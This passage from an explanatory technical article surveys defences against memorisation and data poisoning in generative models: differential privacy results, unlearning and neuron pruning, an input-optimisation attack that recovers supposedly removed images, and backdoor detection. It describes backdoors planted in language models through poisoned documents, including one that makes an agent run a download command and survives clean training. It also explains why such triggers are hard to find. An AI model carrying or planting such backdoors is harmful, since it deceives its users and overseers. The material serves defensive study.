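| FETA-Pro | No | 1 | 120.4 |
| FETA-Pro | No | 10 | 69.0 |
| DP-DM | No | 10 | 97.7 |
| DP-Diffusion | Yes | 10 | 9.8 |
| DP-LDM | Yes | 10 | 8.4 |

Ordinary diffusion models reach an FID of about 3 on the same dataset, so private training comes fairly close if the model has already learned from public images, and remains far behind if it has not. With public pretraining, however, the privacy guarantee covers only the private images. Gong and colleagues point out that public data can also contain private details, and that suitable public data may not exist.

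The added noise does less harm when the images are more alike or when their purpose is to train another model. On 162,770 celebrity faces, FETA-Pro's FID was 20.0 at $\varepsilon=10$ and 7.0 without the noise. A classifier was 95.2% accurate when trained on the private synthetic faces and 95.3% when trained on the non-private ones. On a medical dataset, accuracy fell from 86.3% to 84.3%. A hospital that wants to share data for training classifiers might accept that loss.

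Cheng and colleagues protect the generated images instead of the weights. They use the formula for the best denoiser, a weighted average of the training images, and clip each image's contribution. The noise that the sampler already adds then provides the privacy. Generating one recognisable picture required an $\varepsilon$ of about 200 when every training image contributed. They reduced $\varepsilon$ by drawing a small random subset of the training images for each picture and using a denoiser trained on public images for the last steps.

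For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, this method gave an FID of 27.1 at an $\varepsilon$ of about 11, which is worse than private training that starts from public images. It avoids training on the private data, but each new image uses up more of the privacy budget. The privacy guarantee does not cover an ordinary neural network trained on the private images.

### The cost to language models

Google trained VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model released in 2025, with differential privacy from the start. The training guarantees an $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Sinha and colleagues tested about a million passages from the training data, giving the model 50 tokens and checking whether it continued with the next 50. They found no exact copies, and no near-copies within 10% of the original. Every non-private Gemma model they tested had memorised a detectable amount.

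The table compares the percentage of correct answers on three standard tests to show the loss in accuracy. The comparison models are Gemma 3 (a non-private Google model of the same size) and the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
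| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues describe the result as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. VaultGemma also used a lot of computation for its size. It trained for 100,000 steps on batches of about 518,000 sequences, or some 53 trillion tokens in total, which is four passes through its data. That is over 2,000 times the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Companies often train small models well past that rule, so the increase due to privacy is smaller than this ratio.

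The trivia score fits the way DP-SGD works. It suppresses details that appear in only one document, whether they are useful facts or phone numbers. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that private models often make false statements in place of the missing facts. When VaultGemma wrote encyclopedia-style articles, a smaller share of its claims was correct than for any non-private Gemma model they tested.

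They also fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on Wikipedia articles written after its original training. On AI topics, 37.7% of its claims were correct without privacy, 33.8% at $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6% at $\varepsilon=8$. The model scored 32.9% before fine-tuning, so at $\varepsilon=8$, the strictest setting, it had apparently learned nothing useful about these topics. The drop at $\varepsilon=16$ was not statistically significant, but human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles. A likely cause is that the noise flattens the model's predictions, which gives wrong words more probability. In another experiment, a private model learned a fact only after it had appeared several times.

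### Why protecting one document may not stop 250

Differential privacy limits the influence of one example. To find the limit for a group of $k$ examples, one can imagine removing them one at a time. Each removal changes the probability of a result by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so removing all of them changes it by at most

$$\underbrace{e^{\varepsilon}\times e^{\varepsilon}\times\cdots\times e^{\varepsilon}}_{k\text{ times}}=e^{k\varepsilon}.$$

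The allowance for failure also grows, from $\delta$ to $\delta\,(e^{k\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$.

For the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' attack, the result depends heavily on $\varepsilon$:

| $\varepsilon$ for one document | Limit for one document | Limit for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | about $10^{108}$ |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | about 72 billion |
| 0.01 | 1.01 | about 12 |

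Suppose a model trained on clean data would have a one-in-a-million chance of writing gibberish after the attacker's trigger. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the 250 documents could raise that chance to about 12 in a million, plus a negligible amount from $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the upper bound is 100%, so the calculation gives no useful limit.

VaultGemma's guarantee is weaker still against such an attack. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one would span at least two of VaultGemma's 1,024-token sequences. At $\varepsilon=2$ per sequence, the limit for about 500 sequences is $e^{1000}$. Google's deliberate repetition of documents could raise this limit further, because the guarantee counts each repeated sequence as a separate example. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 would give useful protection, but FETA-Pro's FID on CIFAR-10 was already 120.4 at $\varepsilon=1$, which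 is 100 times looser.

These are worst-case limits, so a private model might still resist 250 poisoned documents. Ramesh and colleagues found that a private model must be trained on a fact several times to learn it, which suggests that the noise can outweigh the effect of small groups of examples. But the developer would have to confirm this resistance by experiment, since the guarantee does not ensure it.

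The same arithmetic applies to memorisation. If a photograph occurs 100 times, the limit on what all its copies reveal is $e^{100\varepsilon}$, so removing duplicates before private training makes the guarantee much more meaningful. Even then, a person who contributed many different documents would have less protection than someone who contributed one.

### Catching copies as the model generates

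Retraining a model may cost too much, so some defences act during generation. If a caption leads to almost the same image from any starting noise, that is a warning sign of memorisation. The system can then alter the caption's words or numerical form, weaken the caption's influence, or steer the denoising away from the stored image. Di and colleagues found that such methods leave many partial copies. They also slow generation, and anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch them off.

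An output filter compares each output with the training data and blocks close matches. The developer has to keep a searchable copy of all the training data, including private data. A filter for exact text misses passages that the model has translated or slightly reworded. If the filter blocks only text from the training set, an attacker can infer from each refusal that the text was in the set, which is a successful membership inference. Cheng and colleagues note that filters reduce visible leakage but do not guarantee protection against new attacks.

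Controls on outputs can also limit the damage from poison. An agent that can contact only approved addresses could not carry out Hu and colleagues' planted download command, even if the backdoor worked. The developer has to anticipate the kind of harm but not the trigger.

### Unlearning and removing neurons

A more lasting remedy is to change the weights so that the model no longer stores the example. NeMo (Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2024) looks for the neurons responsible for a memorised image. It searches the layers through which the caption influences the image, identifies neurons that respond unusually strongly to the memorised caption, tests which of them contribute to the copying, and switches those off. A related method adapts Wanda, a technique for shrinking language models, and removes the 1% of weights with the highest scores in certain layers. Both methods assume that a memorised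 image is stored in a small part of the network.

Two years later, Hintersdorf was a joint lead researcher on a study that undermined that assumption. Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026), in *Finding DoRI*, started from a memorised image $x$ and the list of numbers $y$ that represents its caption. They added random noise to the image and adjusted $y$ to make the pruned model better at denoising it:

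$$y\leftarrow y-\eta\,\nabla_y\left\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,y)\right\|^2.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, and each of the 50 steps uses newly sampled noise $\epsilon$ and a new noise level $t$. The table shows how many of the memorised images Stable Diffusion 1.4 still copied at least once in ten attempts, where a copy is an output with an SSCD similarity above 0.7. ESD and Concept Ablation are designed to unlearn broad concepts, such as a style or a kind of object, and SISS to remove a single image.

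| Treatment | Copied with the original caption | Copied with the adjusted input |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | – |
| NeMo | 20% | 99% |
| Wanda | 0% | 72% |
| ESD | 11% | 98% |
| Concept Ablation | 29% | 97% |
| SISS | – | 39% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 0% | 2% |

For NeMo, a single adjustment brought back 73% of the images. These methods had mostly broken the link between the caption and the image without removing the image. The researchers also reached the same image from each of 100 random starting inputs. Different inputs that produced the same image activated the network as differently as captions for unrelated images did, and led the pruning methods to select different weights. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda eliminated the copies but badly damaged the model's other pictures.

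The test uses the original image to find the input, so it is not an extraction attack as Nasr and colleagues define it. With enough steps, the same procedure could make the model reproduce almost any picture. Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore limited it to 50 steps, at which it recovered at most 2% of images that the model had not memorised. Those images needed about 500 steps. The difference between memorised and other images is good evidence that the pruned model still held the memorised ones. An existing method that searched for ordinary text prompts failed to recover them, so pruning may be adequate for a service whose users can only type, but it is not adequate for a model whose weights anyone can download.

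Kowalczuk and colleagues' own remedy, adversarial fine-tuning, adjusts all the weights. They repeatedly search for inputs that bring back a memorised image and train the model to produce similar but different images from them. They also train it on ordinary images to preserve its other abilities. After five passes, only one heavily duplicated image still came back. The FID improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61, so image quality did not visibly suffer. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, 6% of the memorised images still came back.

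The developer must already know which images the model has memorised and repeat the search for each one. Kowalczuk and colleagues also tested the result with the same kind of attack they had used in training, so a different attack might recover more. Whether an image is hidden or removed also matters legally, because in Cooper and Grimmelmann's view, a pruned model from which someone can still recover a photograph still contains a copy.

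### Finding and removing backdoors

A defender who suspects a backdoor can inspect the model or search for its trigger. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists methods that use the model's weights and a small set of clean data to detect poisoned models, recognise inputs that contain a trigger, or restore normal behaviour. Its summary gives no success rates.

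A defender can check a ten-label classifier for a backdoor by finding the smallest input change that forces each label. An unusually small change suggests a planted trigger. A generative model is harder to check because it has no short list of possible outputs, so the defender has to guess what the backdoor does.

Trying triggers at random is very unlikely to find a backdoor. VaultGemma's vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, for example, allows some $10^{16}$ three-token triggers. Triggers that are almost right rarely activate a backdoor, so they offer little guidance. Gradient-based searches can narrow the options, but a failed search does not prove that there is no backdoor. Looking for signs of poisoning in generated images, as Pan and colleagues did, also requires guessing the affected caption.

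Removing neurons may be more promising against backdoors than against memorised images. If an attacker plants a backdoor by editing fewer than ten neurons, a defender who finds those neurons could switch them off. A backdoor learned from poisoned data may not be concentrated in so few neurons.

Further training on clean data does not require finding the trigger, but it takes computing time and data that the developer knows to be clean. It gradually weakened Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but Hu and colleagues' command-running backdoor survived three stages of clean training. Clean training is also unreliable for removing memorised data, and Sinha and colleagues warn that later private fine-tuning does not erase what a model has already memorised.

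### Which defences cover both weaknesses

| Defence | Memorisation | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing data sources carefully | Keeps out known private sources | Keeps out untrusted sources |
| Removing near-duplicates | Reduces it, but misses single examples | Catches only poison that repeats |
| Differential privacy | Strong protection for unrepeated examples | Guarantee covers only very small groups, unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny |
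| Checking outputs | Blocks recognisable copies | Blocks anticipated harms |
| Early stopping | Works on large, varied datasets | Little help |
| Unlearning and neuron removal | Works for known examples, if thorough | Possible only if someone finds the backdoor |
| Hashes | No help | Detect later tampering |
| Trigger search and clean training | Little help | Unreliable |

Choosing data sources and checking outputs help against both memorisation and poisoning because these methods do not depend on how the model stores an example. Differential privacy also addresses both by limiting each example's influence, but at its usual settings it protects individuals much better than it stops coordinated attackers.
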